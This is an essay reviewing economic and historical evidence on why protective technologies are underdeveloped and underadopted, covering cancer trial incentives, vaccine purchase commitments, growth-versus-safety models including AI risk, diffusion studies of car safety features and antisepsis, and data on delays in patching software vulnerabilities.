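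Trial length matters because a US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies nearly always file before trials begin. Suppose a drug reaches the market T years after the company files. If each year's benefits count for δ times as much as the previous year's, the share of the drug's benefits that falls under the patent is 1 − δ^(20 − T). With δ at 0.95, that share is 58 percent after a 3-year trial and 10 percent after an 18-year trial. Society also wants drugs sooner, but the company's preference for the short trial is much stronger. US law restores some of the lost time, up to five years.

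Companies may also be too impatient, perhaps because managers care too much about short-term results. If a company discounts each year by a further 5 percent, the two shares fall to 36 and 4 percent.

Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials registered between 1973 and 2011 to patients' survival rates. There were more than 17,000 trials for cancers that had come back after treatment, which few patients survive for long. There were nearly 12,000 for cancers that had spread to distant organs, about 6,000 for localised cancers, and only about 500 for cancer prevention. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9 percent fewer trials.

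By itself, this could mean that early cancers offer fewer scientific opportunities, or that dying patients will pay more. So Budish and colleagues looked separately at leukaemias and lymphomas. Regulators accept changes in blood counts as a stand-in for survival (a "surrogate endpoint") when judging drugs for these cancers, so a trial doesn't have to wait for deaths. Blood cancers with longer survival did not have fewer trials. The deadliest blood cancers also had about as many trials as other equally deadly cancers, which suggests that blood cancers aren't simply easier to study.

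Even a public-spirited funder would do more research if trials were shorter, so this result doesn't show that companies are making the wrong choices. To test whether they are, Budish and colleagues compared publicly and privately funded trials. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. Public bodies funded essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. The sponsor is unknown for about half of all trials, which makes the comparison less certain, though the missing information would bias it only if it were related to survival.

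Budish and colleagues estimated that if trials for other cancers had been as short as those for blood cancers, Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 would have lived about 890,000 more years in total. At $100,000 per year of life, that is worth $89 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. They warn that this estimate does not measure the distortion in companies' research choices, because shorter trials would be valuable even if companies already made the right choices.

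In this case, the disadvantage applies to slow research of any kind, including research on treatments for early cancer. It is greatest for prevention because benefits take longest to appear in healthy people, but it disappears when a quick test can show whether the prevention works. All six drugs that US regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. For the cervical cancer vaccines, for example, trials only had to show that they prevented HPV infection.

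Heart disease is an encouraging case. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded over several decades, identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major risk factors. Companies could then test preventive drugs by measuring whether they lowered either, and almost all the main heart drugs reached the market this way. Partly because of these drugs, the age-adjusted death rate from heart disease has halved since 1968. But drugs that do patients no good could also reach the market if companies test them using a measure that doesn't reliably predict patients' health. For instance, a drug that lowers the protein doctors use to monitor prostate cancer may not help anyone live longer.

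Public funding for long trials and better surrogate endpoints would help whether the problem is patents or companies' impatience. Starting the patent term when a drug goes on sale would fix only the patent problem, and Budish and colleagues can't tell which problem matters more.

### Promising to buy

A company that develops a vaccine for poor countries also risks being offered too low a price to recover its research spending. Suppose it spends $500 million on research and could then make 100 million doses for $2 each. Once it has spent the money, a government or charity can offer $3 a dose, and the company will do better to accept than to sell nothing. But it would recover only $100 million of the $500 million, so a company that expected this wouldn't start. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

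An advance market commitment solves it by setting the terms before the company invests. If donors promise 8 a dose for the first 100 million doses, the company can expect to earn 600 million more than its production costs and has a reason to develop the vaccine.

Around 2010, donors committed $1.5 billion to a pilot for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The donors paid a premium for the first doses, and the companies agreed to keep supplying the vaccine at lower prices (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011, *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*). Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that companies had developed three vaccines and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives.

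It is much less clear how many of those lives the commitment itself saved. American children had been receiving an earlier pneumococcal vaccine since 2000, so companies already knew that such a vaccine was possible. Some of the new vaccines might have reached poor countries without the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, a post presenting outside evaluations of the 2020 paper, lists robustness checks on the paper's estimates as an obvious next step.

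The donors spent about $2,100 for each life saved if the commitment deserves all the credit, and about $21,000 if it deserves a tenth. Even the higher figure is very cheap by the standard of $100,000 for a single year of life, although the donors' money wasn't the programme's only cost. So the pilot may well have been an excellent way to get vaccines to children without showing that a promise can bring about a difficult new invention. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, found that the best design differs markedly depending on how far a product has been developed. A promise that worked for pneumococcal vaccines might therefore do little to bring about an HIV vaccine.

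### Safety as a luxury

Economic growth might correct some of the shortfall by itself. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) models a society whose inventors can work either on consumer goods or on technologies that save lives. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The revealed preference for health care*, Jones compares growth to Russian roulette, because nearly all new ideas make people better off but there is a tiny chance that one will kill a great many of them. He asks whether a society that is already rich should keep taking that risk.

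The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let γ be the percentage by which the value of one more unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. Suppose a year of life is initially worth 4 times a year's consumption. The table shows how that multiple changes as people get richer, using the standard utility function with three values of γ.

| Consumption | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
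|---|---|---|---|
| Initial level | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Twice as high | 3.4 | 4.7 | 9 |
| Four times as high | 3 | 5.4 | 19 |

If γ is 2, someone who becomes four times as rich will value a year of life at 76 times their initial consumption, or 19 times their new consumption. A second car adds little for someone who already has one, but another year of life lets them enjoy everything else they have. If γ is 0.5, people still want more goods almost as much as before, and the multiple falls.

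A rising multiple isn't quite enough to shift spending towards safety, because there is less danger left to remove as a society gets safer. Suppose that a 1 percent increase in safety goods reduces the death rate by β percent. When both kinds of goods grow by 1 percent, a year of life becomes about γ − 1 percent more valuable relative to consumption (once people are rich), but the remaining danger shrinks by β percent. Safety therefore takes a growing share of spending only if γ is greater than 1 + β. In that case, Jones concludes, the best rate of consumption growth could be far below what is feasible, and in some cases zero. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that growth in this model competes with safety for inventors but isn't itself harmful.

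US health spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in 1960 to more than 17 percent in recent years, which fits the theory, but individuals don't behave as if health were a luxury. In US studies cited by Kremer and Snyder, from a time when most people had no insurance, people with 10 percent higher incomes spent only 2 to 7 percent more on health. Studies of more recent, better-insured Americans find almost no relationship between income and health spending. The national and individual evidence may be compatible, since rich and poor people in the same year choose from the same treatments, while a country gets new treatments as it grows. In that case, the national trend could reflect new technology and wider insurance as much as a growing taste for safety.

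Health spending also combines prevention with treatment, so a country could spend ever more on saving lives while its companies continued to neglect vaccines. In the example of the 100 people, doubling what everyone would pay raises the maximum revenue to 2 million for the vaccine and 3.8 million for the drug. A vaccine that costs 1.5 million to develop is now profitable, but the company still earns far more from the drug. Greater wealth can therefore lead companies to develop protective inventions without removing the bias against them.

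### Can faster growth make the world safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner extended Jones's approach to cover existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. In his 2020 model, economic growth raises the yearly risk, other things being equal, until people become rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Slower growth could therefore keep a society in the dangerous period for longer.

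*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two reasons why speeding up all technology might reduce the total risk. One is that a society spends less time at each dangerous stage. Suppose a technology has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year until a later invention makes it safe. The total risk is 9.5 percent if that invention takes 100 years and 4.9 percent if it takes 50. The other reason is that a richer society will give up more consumption for safety. Under good policy, the annual risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, and faster growth makes it fall sooner.

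However, moving faster doesn't help if the danger comes from the act of inventing. If each of 100 new technologies has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when someone first tries it, the total risk is 9.5 percent whether the inventions take a century or a decade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also allow that acceleration can increase risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself is dangerous. In a later version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

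Harris's *Summary* (2023) of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad describes the objection that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model ties risk to total consumption, although the risks people fear most come from particular technologies. For example, a country could double its consumption without doing any research on dangerous viruses.

Coordination seems to me a more serious problem, because a society willing to pay for safety may be unable to buy it. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's model, a commenter points out that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however much they consume. A rich country may want safety more than a poor one, but also have more money for weapons. Each of two rival countries would accept a limit on both, but neither will stop alone, just as neither airline would screen its bags alone when screening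 was too expensive.

Competing companies can have the same problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of catastrophe on one side of a cutoff and lowers it on the other. So wealth alone doesn't guarantee that competitors will choose safety, and the outcome depends partly on market structure and regulation.

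According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Jones returned to these questions for AI in 2024 and 2025, asking how much existential risk to accept in exchange for growth and how much to spend on reducing it. The amount worth spending can be very large. At $100,000 for each year of life, removing a 1 percent chance that someone will lose 40 years is worth $40,000 for that person alone. If the spending would remove only a tenth of that risk, it should be no more than $4,000.

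Nobody has measured how much a given amount of AI safety research reduces danger, but in Gan's scenario that amount can determine whether a developer meets its limits on both risk and delay. The developer must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent while delaying its most capable model by no more than a year. The research needed to make that model safe enough would take about 17 months even if the developer devoted all its computing power to it. These figures are based on forecasters' judgments. If safety research were half as productive as the forecasters assume, the developer couldn't meet both limits however it divided its computing power.

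## Do protective technologies spread more slowly than others?

The American sociologist Everett Rogers, who studied how new ideas spread, thought it was unusually hard to persuade people to adopt preventive measures, and some famous cases fit his view. But nobody appears to have tested it across a wide range of technologies. The largest study of adoption speed doesn't record which technologies are protective. Researchers have come closest to a direct comparison in the car industry, where required safety equipment spread faster than optional extras.

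### Paying for something not to happen

A preventive innovation is something people adopt now to avoid a possible unwanted event later. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) argued that such innovations spread rather slowly, partly because the reward comes late.

The benefit is also uncertain, and the people who receive it don't notice it, because it is the absence of a harm. Suppose a vaccine cuts the risk of an illness from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and 1,000 people take it. Of these, 980 would have stayed well without it. The vaccine prevents 18 illnesses, but none of those 18 people can tell that it helped them. The only people with a memorable experience are the 2 who fall ill despite the vaccine, and they may tell their friends that it doesn't work.

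Rogers (2003) argued in *Diffusion of Innovations* that how fast people adopt something new depends partly on how they perceive five of its attributes. He considered relative advantage and compatibility especially important. The table scores a childhood vaccine and a mobile phone on all five.

| Attribute | Childhood vaccine | Mobile phone |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage (how much better it seems than what came before) | Low to medium: a large benefit for a few children, whom nobody can identify | High: useful from the first day |
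| Compatibility (fit with people's values, experience and needs) | Medium: fits a routine clinic visit, but means injecting a healthy child | High: most buyers already use a telephone |
| Complexity (difficulty of understanding and use) | Low, which helps: a nurse does the work | Medium: the buyer has to learn how to use it |
| Trialability (scope for trying it out first) | Low: a trial would teach the parent nothing | High: a friend can lend one |
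| Observability (how visible the results are to others) | Low: a healthy child looks the same either way | High: people use phones in public |

The vaccine scores better only on complexity, so the theory predicts that it will spread more slowly. These scores are judgments, though, and it is easy to find virtues in a product that everyone already owns. *Diffusion of Innovations and HIV/AIDS* (Bertrand, 2004) used the same attributes to analyse why HIV prevention is difficult, but that kind of analysis starts from a known outcome. The attributes also describe a choice individuals make for themselves. If a health service buys the vaccine and offers it at every routine visit, a parent's opinion of its relative advantage matters much less.

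A preventive innovation can also fail for reasons unrelated to prevention. In Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of 200 families, a health worker spent two years urging housewives to boil their drinking water. She visited 21 families between 15 and 25 times each and persuaded 11 of them. The invisibility of germs was one obstacle, and one woman asked how creatures too small to see could hurt a grown person. But Rogers blames the failure mainly on a local custom by which only sick people drank boiled water. Villagers might have resisted just as firmly if she had promoted boiled water for its taste.

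Technologies that aren't protective, such as the metric system, can also score low. Rogers contrasts mobile phones and video recorders, which took only a few years to become widespread in the United States, with seat belts and the metric system, which needed decades. A painkiller reduces a harm but scores well because the user feels the effect within the hour. So the theory predicts a bias against delayed and invisible benefits, which affects many but not all protective technologies, and some other technologies too.

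### Thousands of adoption curves

*Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) compares a much broader set of technologies than earlier studies did. It uses an expanded version of the Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) dataset, with 5,990 national time series covering 130 technologies and 228 countries. The technologies range from canals to social media, and the oldest went on sale in 1743.

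Greene and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each series:

adoption in year t = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

In the fitted curve, L is the level at which adoption flattens out, t₀ is the year it reaches half of L, and k is the curve's steepness, used to measure speed. A rise from 10 to 90 percent of L takes ln(81)/k years, or about 4.4/k. The median k was 0.16, which gives 27.5 years. Greene and colleagues dropped any series that the curve fitted badly, leaving 1,750 series on 112 technologies (their methods section gives 1,555).

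Technologies spread faster if they were newer, smaller and cheaper, or shorter-lived, or if they used less material for their price. Simple products spread faster than complex ones, as did standardised products compared with customised ones. Technologies that replaced an existing one spread more slowly than those that didn't. Characteristics of the country explained less of the variation in speed than characteristics of the technology, and no combination of characteristics explained more than 32 percent of it.

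Greene and colleagues were looking for lessons for climate policy and didn't record whether a technology was protective, so their results can't show whether protective technologies spread more slowly. The data do include some protective technologies, such as vaccines (13 entries, some for different doses of the same vaccine) and air pollution controls (two entries). The food and health category, which presumably includes the vaccines, has a median k of 0.20, or about 22 years from 10 to 90 percent. That is slower than digital technology (17 years) but faster than transport (37) and infrastructure (55). This is only weak evidence about protective technologies, because the category presumably also includes foods, and governments organise much of the world's vaccination.

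No other study seems to have filled this gap, although the data to do so exist. Comin and Hobijn (2009) published adoption data on more than 100 technologies in over 150 countries, and *Comprehensive national-level technology adoption dataset (1720-2022)* (Tankwa, 2025) covers 292 territories. Someone would still have to label the technologies by purpose and compare protective ones with the rest. Until then, the claim that protective technologies spread more slowly as a class rests on theory and selected cases.

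The HATCH results show that casual comparisons between technologies can mislead. A technology that reached the market a decade later had a predicted growth rate (k) 0.02 higher. If a safety device has a k of 0.16, a phone that arrives thirty years later has an expected k of 0.22 just because it came later. The phone would go from 10 to 90 percent in 20 years instead of 27.5, even if people wanted both equally. Size and price also matter. Flood barriers are large, long-lived and built to order, so a fair test would compare them with bridges or canals.

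The parameter k also can't show whether a technology is underadopted, because it measures only how quickly adoption approaches its ceiling, however low that ceiling is. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the speed of adoption, not its final extent.

### Ether and carbolic acid

Surgeons gained anaesthesia and antisepsis within about twenty years of each other. In *Slow Ideas*, the surgeon Atul Gawande (2013) describes how differently the two spread. On October 16, 1846, a Boston dentist, William Morton, publicly demonstrated that inhaling a gas could spare a patient the pain of an operation. A surgeon published a report on November 18 and mentioned that the secret gas smelled of ether. Surgeons in Paris and London were using ether by mid-December, and surgeons in most regions of the world were using it by the following June. Within seven years, virtually every hospital in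 the United States and Britain had adopted anaesthesia.

Infection was the most common cause of death among surgical patients and killed as many as half of those who had major operations. In 1867, the surgeon Joseph Lister reported that cleaning hands, wounds and instruments with carbolic acid greatly reduced deaths. Twenty years later, surgeons at the hospital where Morton had demonstrated ether soaked their instruments in carbolic acid but barely washed their hands. They still operated in coats stiff with old blood and reused sponges without sterilising them. Lister's recommendations took about a generation to become routine.

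Gawande considers several explanations for the difference and rejects them. Both inventions seemed bizarre to surgeons at the time. Both were also hard to use, and an imprecise dose of chloroform, which many surgeons used instead of ether, could kill. He doesn't think money explains the difference either, since a lower death rate should have attracted patients, and living patients were more likely to pay their bills.

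He gives two reasons instead. The first is that pain was immediate and visible, while germs were invisible and harmed patients well after the operation. The second is that anaesthesia spared surgeons from cutting into screaming patients, whereas carbolic acid burned their hands.

Gawande may be too quick to dismiss money as an explanation. Patients could tell whether an operation hurt, but they couldn't easily find out whether one surgeon's patients got fewer infections than another's. A surgeon who took more care would therefore gain few customers by it, as with secure software. Both of Gawande's reasons are plausible, but each would make antisepsis spread more slowly than anesthesia, so comparing the two innovations can't show how much each reason mattered.

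The pair is also an imperfect test of whether people are biased against protection, because anaesthesia reduces a harm too. Its spread suggests that people adopt protection quickly when the harm is certain, immediate and obvious to whoever makes the decision.

It is debatable how slowly antisepsis spread. Antisepsis was a collection of habits, and surgeons who soaked their instruments but not their hands had adopted part of it. Many German surgeons took it up in the 1870s. Lister himself later gave up his carbolic spray, so not all of the early resistance was foolish. Taking a generation to spread is also close to the HATCH median of 27.5 years. The measures aren't the same, but the spread of anaesthesia looks more unusual than that of antisepsis.

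Some of the same neglect persists even though germ theory is no longer in doubt. In a few community hospitals that Gawande visited in northern India, only 4 percent of birth attendants washed their hands before vaginal examinations. Fewer than 10 percent of newborns received adequate warming, even though holding a baby against the mother's skin costs nothing and cuts deaths among small or premature babies by a third. One nurse had learned the technique in a class, but she would probably never find out if a chilled baby later died of pneumonia, because chilled babies usually look fine and go home within a day.

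### New cars and old cars

Cars allow a better comparison because their safety and comfort features reach the same buyers through the same dealers. Zoepf and Heywood (2012), in *Characterizations of Deployment Rates in Automotive Technology*, fitted logistic curves to the spread of a wide variety of features on US cars and found that required safety features and emissions controls spread faster than optional features. Regulation covered these features more than any others, so their faster spread doesn't show that buyers preferred safety. However, Zoepf and Heywood found no clear causal link between an early requirement and rapid growth. Zoepf (2011), in *Automotive features*, also reports that the lag between a feature's first use and its fastest spread had fallen to about ten years for all types of feature.

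A new feature still takes decades to reach nearly every car on the road. The table uses estimates from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), which combines feature lists with US registration records. A model line counts as offering a feature if the feature was standard or optional.

| Feature | Introduced | Model lines offering it nine years later | Year it reaches 95% of registered vehicles | Years needed |
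|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 37% | 2034 | 39 |
| Rear parking sensors | 1995 | 24% | 2043 | 48 |
| Rear cameras | 2002 | 63% | 2040 | 38 |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | 2004 | 31% | After 2050 | More than 46 |
| Lane departure warning | 2005 | 34% | 2045 | 40 |
| Front automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 39% | 2045 | 39 |
| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | 61% | 2045 | 38 |
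| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | 2014 | 54% | After 2050 | More than 36 |

Much of this delay comes from waiting for old cars to wear out, not from reluctance to buy safety technology. Stability control, which helps a driver avoid skidding, has been compulsory on new light vehicles in the United States since September 2011, but it won't be available on 95 percent of registered vehicles until 2034. So 23 of the 39 years come after the point when hardly anyone could buy a new car without it. According to the National Safety Council, the average US passenger vehicle is now 12.8 years old, about 10 percent older than a decade ago.

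Keeping a sound car that lacks stability control isn't underadoption either, because replacing it early would usually cost far more than stability control would save. Only new cars sold without a feature that was worth its cost might count as underadoption.

Data on emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, can separate refusal by buyers from lack of availability. In 2023, the feature was standard on 20.6 percent of registered vehicles and optional on another 15.7 percent, but only about 27.5 percent had it. So roughly 9 percent of vehicles lacked it because a buyer had directly turned it down, which is only about one in eight of the vehicles without it. The other 64 percent of vehicles lacked it because that model and year didn't offer it.

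But carmakers had been reluctant too. Nine years after emergency braking went on sale, it was standard on only 6 percent of new model lines. Twenty carmakers then voluntarily pledged to fit it to nearly all their light vehicles by the production year beginning in September 2022, and Automotive Fleet's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light duty vehicles* reports that all 20 kept the pledge. Nearly every new light vehicle these companies made then had emergency braking, while barely more than a quarter of the vehicles on the road had it. Similarly, MITRE, a US research organisation that pools carmakers' safety data, found that five of the 14 driver-assistance features it studied had reached more than 90 percent of new vehicles.

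When emergency braking was optional, about 44 percent of the vehicles had it, compared with 63 percent for rear cameras. (These shares follow from Highway Loss Data Institute estimates, which rely on data from 13 manufacturers.) Rogers would probably have expected this difference, because a camera helps with parking every day, while emergency braking might prevent one crash in a decade. Differences in price and in the types of car that offered each option could also explain it.

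The nearest thing to a comfort feature in the table is adaptive cruise control with lane centring, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead. With only this feature and emergency braking to compare, whether comfort spreads faster than safety depends on the method of comparison. Adaptive cruise control with lane centring will reach 95 percent of vehicles later than emergency braking will, but it also went on sale eight years later. Nine years after its introduction, 54 percent of model lines offered it, compared with 39 percent for emergency braking at the same age. That difference may partly reflect the tendency of newer technologies to spread faster.

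When people can add protection to something they already own, they don't have to wait until they replace it. A smoke alarm works in an old house, and a software patch can reach an old computer overnight, so slow replacement doesn't explain slow adoption in those cases.

### Remembered failures and forgotten devices

The most striking historical case is probably scurvy, which once killed more sailors on long voyages than warfare and accidents did. In 1601, the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the men on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three had died by the halfway point of the voyage. The naval physician James Lind confirmed the value of citrus fruit with an experiment in 1747, but the British Navy didn't adopt it until 1795, and the merchant marine didn't until 1865. Rogers points out that the same navy readily accepted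 new ships and guns.

Lind's experiment shows why an admiral might hesitate to adopt a new remedy, even though that contrast looks like strong evidence of a bias against protection. Lind compared citrus fruit with five other remedies: sea water, vinegar, cider, nutmeg and a dilute acid. All six had supporters who believed they were protective, but only citrus fruit cured the patients within days. A navy that quickly adopted every proposed remedy would have given its sailors the ineffective ones too. People remember citrus because it worked, and historians write less about the ineffective remedies the navy sensibly resisted, so the historical record makes caution about new protection look more foolish than it was.

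Selective retelling can make protective inventions seem to spread more slowly than commercial ones even when they don't. Suppose there are 100 inventions of each kind, and in each group 30 spread quickly and 70 slowly. Writers retell half of the slow protective cases, because people died during the delay, but only a tenth of the fast ones. For commercial inventions, they retell half of the fast cases and a tenth of the slow ones, because fast growth makes a better story. The record then contains 35 slow and 3 fast protective inventions, and 7 slow and 15 fast commercial ones. A reader would conclude that 92 percent of protective inventions spread slowly, compared with 32 percent of commercial ones, although the true figure is 70 percent for both.

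Some commercial inventions also fail or spread slowly. The Dvorak keyboard, designed in 1932 to make typing faster and easier, had almost no users seventy years later. Rogers considers it far superior to the standard layout, though some economists have disputed this. Even hybrid corn, which became a great success, was tried for many years by the typical Iowa farmer before he switched to it completely.

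Large datasets reduce this problem but don't remove it. Greene and colleagues note that HATCH favours technologies that succeeded, because it can only include those with published adoption figures. A safety device that sold a few thousand units and then disappeared is missing from HATCH, just as it is from history books. If protective technologies fail more often than others at this early stage, a study of the survivors would miss most of the bias against them.

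Mandates and subsidies cause a different problem because they can make a protective technology spread quickly even if few people would have chosen it. Adoption rates then reflect political will as much as demand. Governments may also wait to require a feature until it is already popular. Rear cameras were standard or optional on 63 percent of new model lines in 2011, seven years before the United States made them compulsory. A simple comparison of required and optional features would therefore overstate the law's effect, since some of the growth would have happened anyway.

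### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would have to start with inventions as they entered the market, before anyone knew which would succeed. Researchers could find them in old trade catalogues, patent records or lists of newly approved products, which would include products that soon disappeared. Raters who didn't know how each product had fared would judge how useful it would have been if any harm it prevented had not existed. They would also rate how soon its benefit appeared, how visible the benefit was, and how much of it went to the buyer.

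The researchers would then pair each protective product with another of similar age, price, lifespan and complexity, sold to similar customers. They would measure adoption among people who were making a choice, such as people buying new cars. They would record the final level of adoption as well as the speed, and analyse the years before any mandate or subsidy separately. The small number of independent cases would be a problem, because HATCH contains only a modest number of clearly protective technologies, and one vaccine tracked in a hundred countries still counts as one case.

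Car features may be the best place to begin, because dozens of them have been sold in the same showrooms and carmakers know which options each buyer chose. If protective features spread more slowly than the non-protective features they were matched with, that would be the first systematic evidence of a bias against adopting them. If the gap disappeared among features whose benefits were equally quick and visible, Rogers would be right about the cause, and a comfort feature with hard-to-see benefits should sell just as badly as a protective one. To show that protective features were underadopted, researchers would also need to estimate what each feature cost and saved.

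## Why do organisations leave known software flaws unpatched?

A security patch is usually free, and anyone who runs the software can normally install it as soon as it comes out. A car buyer, by contrast, may have to pay extra for emergency braking or wait for a model that offers it. Patching therefore shows how far a protective technology spreads when it is available and free.

The best evidence concerns known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogues. CISA lists a flaw only if it has evidence of attacks and a remedy is available (Edwards, 2024, *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*). Many organisations still leave these flaws unfixed for months.

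### From discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source software library, meaning that anyone can read and reuse its code, and billions of devices rely on it for encryption. In 2026, Anthropic used its AI model Claude Mythos Preview to find a flaw in it that would have let an attacker forge security certificates and run, for example, a fake banking website that looked genuine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes what happens after a discovery like this.

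Security researchers first reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and check whether a fix already exists. They then report it to the code's maintainers, who design and release a fix. By convention, the researchers keep the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, to give users time to update.

wolfSSL's maintainers have now released a patch, but most people who depend on the library have never heard of it, because it sits inside other companies' products. Each manufacturer has to put the new version into its own software, test it and send an update to its customers, who may then have to install it. In comments published by The IT Nerd (2026), in *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched*, Sharon Hagi of the security company Finite State estimates that this takes months for connected devices.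 Some of them have no way to receive an update at all.

A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the new version of a program with the old one to find the flaw. Greig (2026) reports that Google's researchers found hackers getting better at using AI to do this. A patch can therefore leave anyone who hasn't installed it in more danger than before.

### How much stays open

The telecoms company Verizon studies data breaches each year, and its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers the year to October 2025. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the study found that more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of their known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20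 percent, which made flaws the most common way in.

The 26 percent figure makes patching look worse than it is, because a flaw presumably doesn't count as fully fixed when an organisation has patched 99 of its 100 affected computers. Qualys, a security company that contributed data to the study, instead counts each flaw on each machine separately. Abbasi reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that 35 percent of these instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent a year earlier. About 9 percent stayed open in the long run.

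A few unpatched machines can produce a figure as low as Verizon's. If 9 percent of machines missed a patch at random, an organisation with 14 affected machines would have only a 27 percent chance of patching all of them (0.91 to the power of 14). Unpatched machines probably cluster in neglected systems, so this is only a rough estimate. Counting instances gives a better idea of how much work organisations do, but counting full fixes may be a better guide to their safety, because an attacker may need only one unpatched machine.

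The amount of work has grown, with the number of KEV instances in Qualys's records rising from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The table shows what happened to these instances, based on Abbasi's figures and some simple arithmetic.

| Year | Instances | Closed by day 28 | Still open at day 28 | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 38 million | 31 million | 45% |
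| 2024 | 295.8 million | 216 million | 80 million | 27% |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 343 million | 184 million | 35% |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of instances closed within 28 days grew by 59 percent, but the total number of instances grew by 78 percent, so the share closed within 28 days fell.

Abbasi concludes that human-run patching has reached a structural limit and that only automation can close the gap. Qualys sells such automation, and one bad year after two good ones is weak evidence of a limit. Organisations closed a larger share of instances in 2025 than in 2022, even though they had nearly eight times as many to fix. The totals may also have risen partly because Qualys scanned more machines, in which case there would also have been more people to patch them. Verizon's count per organisation is a better measure of the load. The median number of KEVs an organisation had to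 fix rose from 11 to 16.

### Why the medians disagree

Other studies give very different figures for how long patching takes. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 days for flaws with no known exploitation. Two years earlier, Edwards's report for the security-ratings company Bitsight gave 175 days for flaws known to be exploited and 621 days for others. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) gives 1,668 days for critical flaws, a figure so much higher that it probably measures something other than patching time.

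| Study | Clock starts | What it counts | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys | Detection | KEV instances | 9 days |
| Verizon | Detection | KEVs fixed everywhere in an organisation | 43 days |
| Moody's | Public disclosure | Exploited flaws | 87 days |
| Bitsight | Detection from outside | KEVs on internet-facing systems | 175 days |

Much of the gap can come from whether patching time is measured per machine or per company, and from which date. Suppose a flaw becomes public on day 0, CISA lists it on day 30, and a company's scanner finds it on 100 machines on day 35. The company patches 90 of them on day 44 and the last 10 on day 78. The median machine was patched 9 days after detection, 14 days after CISA's listing and 44 days after disclosure. The company finished patching 43 days after detection and 78 days after disclosure. The Qualys and Verizon medians could therefore both be correct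 for the same organisations.

The starting dates are unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, looked for the date on which attackers began to exploit each flaw, but found that most of the available dates recorded only when a catalogue had listed it. More than a thousand dates fell on days when a catalogue was listing or importing a backlog. Counting from the listing date can therefore miss weeks in which attackers were already exploiting a flaw.

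The samples differ too. Qualys's figures come from organisations that already use vulnerability-management tools. Bitsight scans the whole internet from outside, so it covers only internet-facing systems but includes organisations that may have nobody in charge of security. Moody's also used Bitsight data, from February 2026, but only for flaws disclosed in the previous two years. That excludes older flaws, such as one from 2012 in the web programming language PHP that Edwards still found on many education networks. The drop from 175 to 87 days therefore doesn't show that patching became twice as fast.

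If organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of KEVs, most KEVs have no repair time to measure. Verizon's 43-day median presumably covers only the ones they fixed, so it makes patching look quicker than it is.

Most of these data come from companies that sell security products and benefit when the problem looks serious. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), for example, reports that more than half of affected machines remained unfixed in nearly every product category, then recommends Tenable's own platform. Tenable and Qualys both contributed data to Verizon's study, so their agreement with it isn't independent confirmation. However, the Moody's and Bitsight figures both show organisations fixing exploited flaws sooner than other flaws, as one would expect if organisations respond to visible danger.

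### Unwilling or unable?

An organisation may leave a flaw unpatched because it would rather spend the time on something else, or because it doesn't have the people to fix it. Chainguard, a software security company, surveyed 1,300 security leaders. The IT Nerd reports that 66 percent of those at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation knowingly left serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27 percent at companies with less than $250 million.

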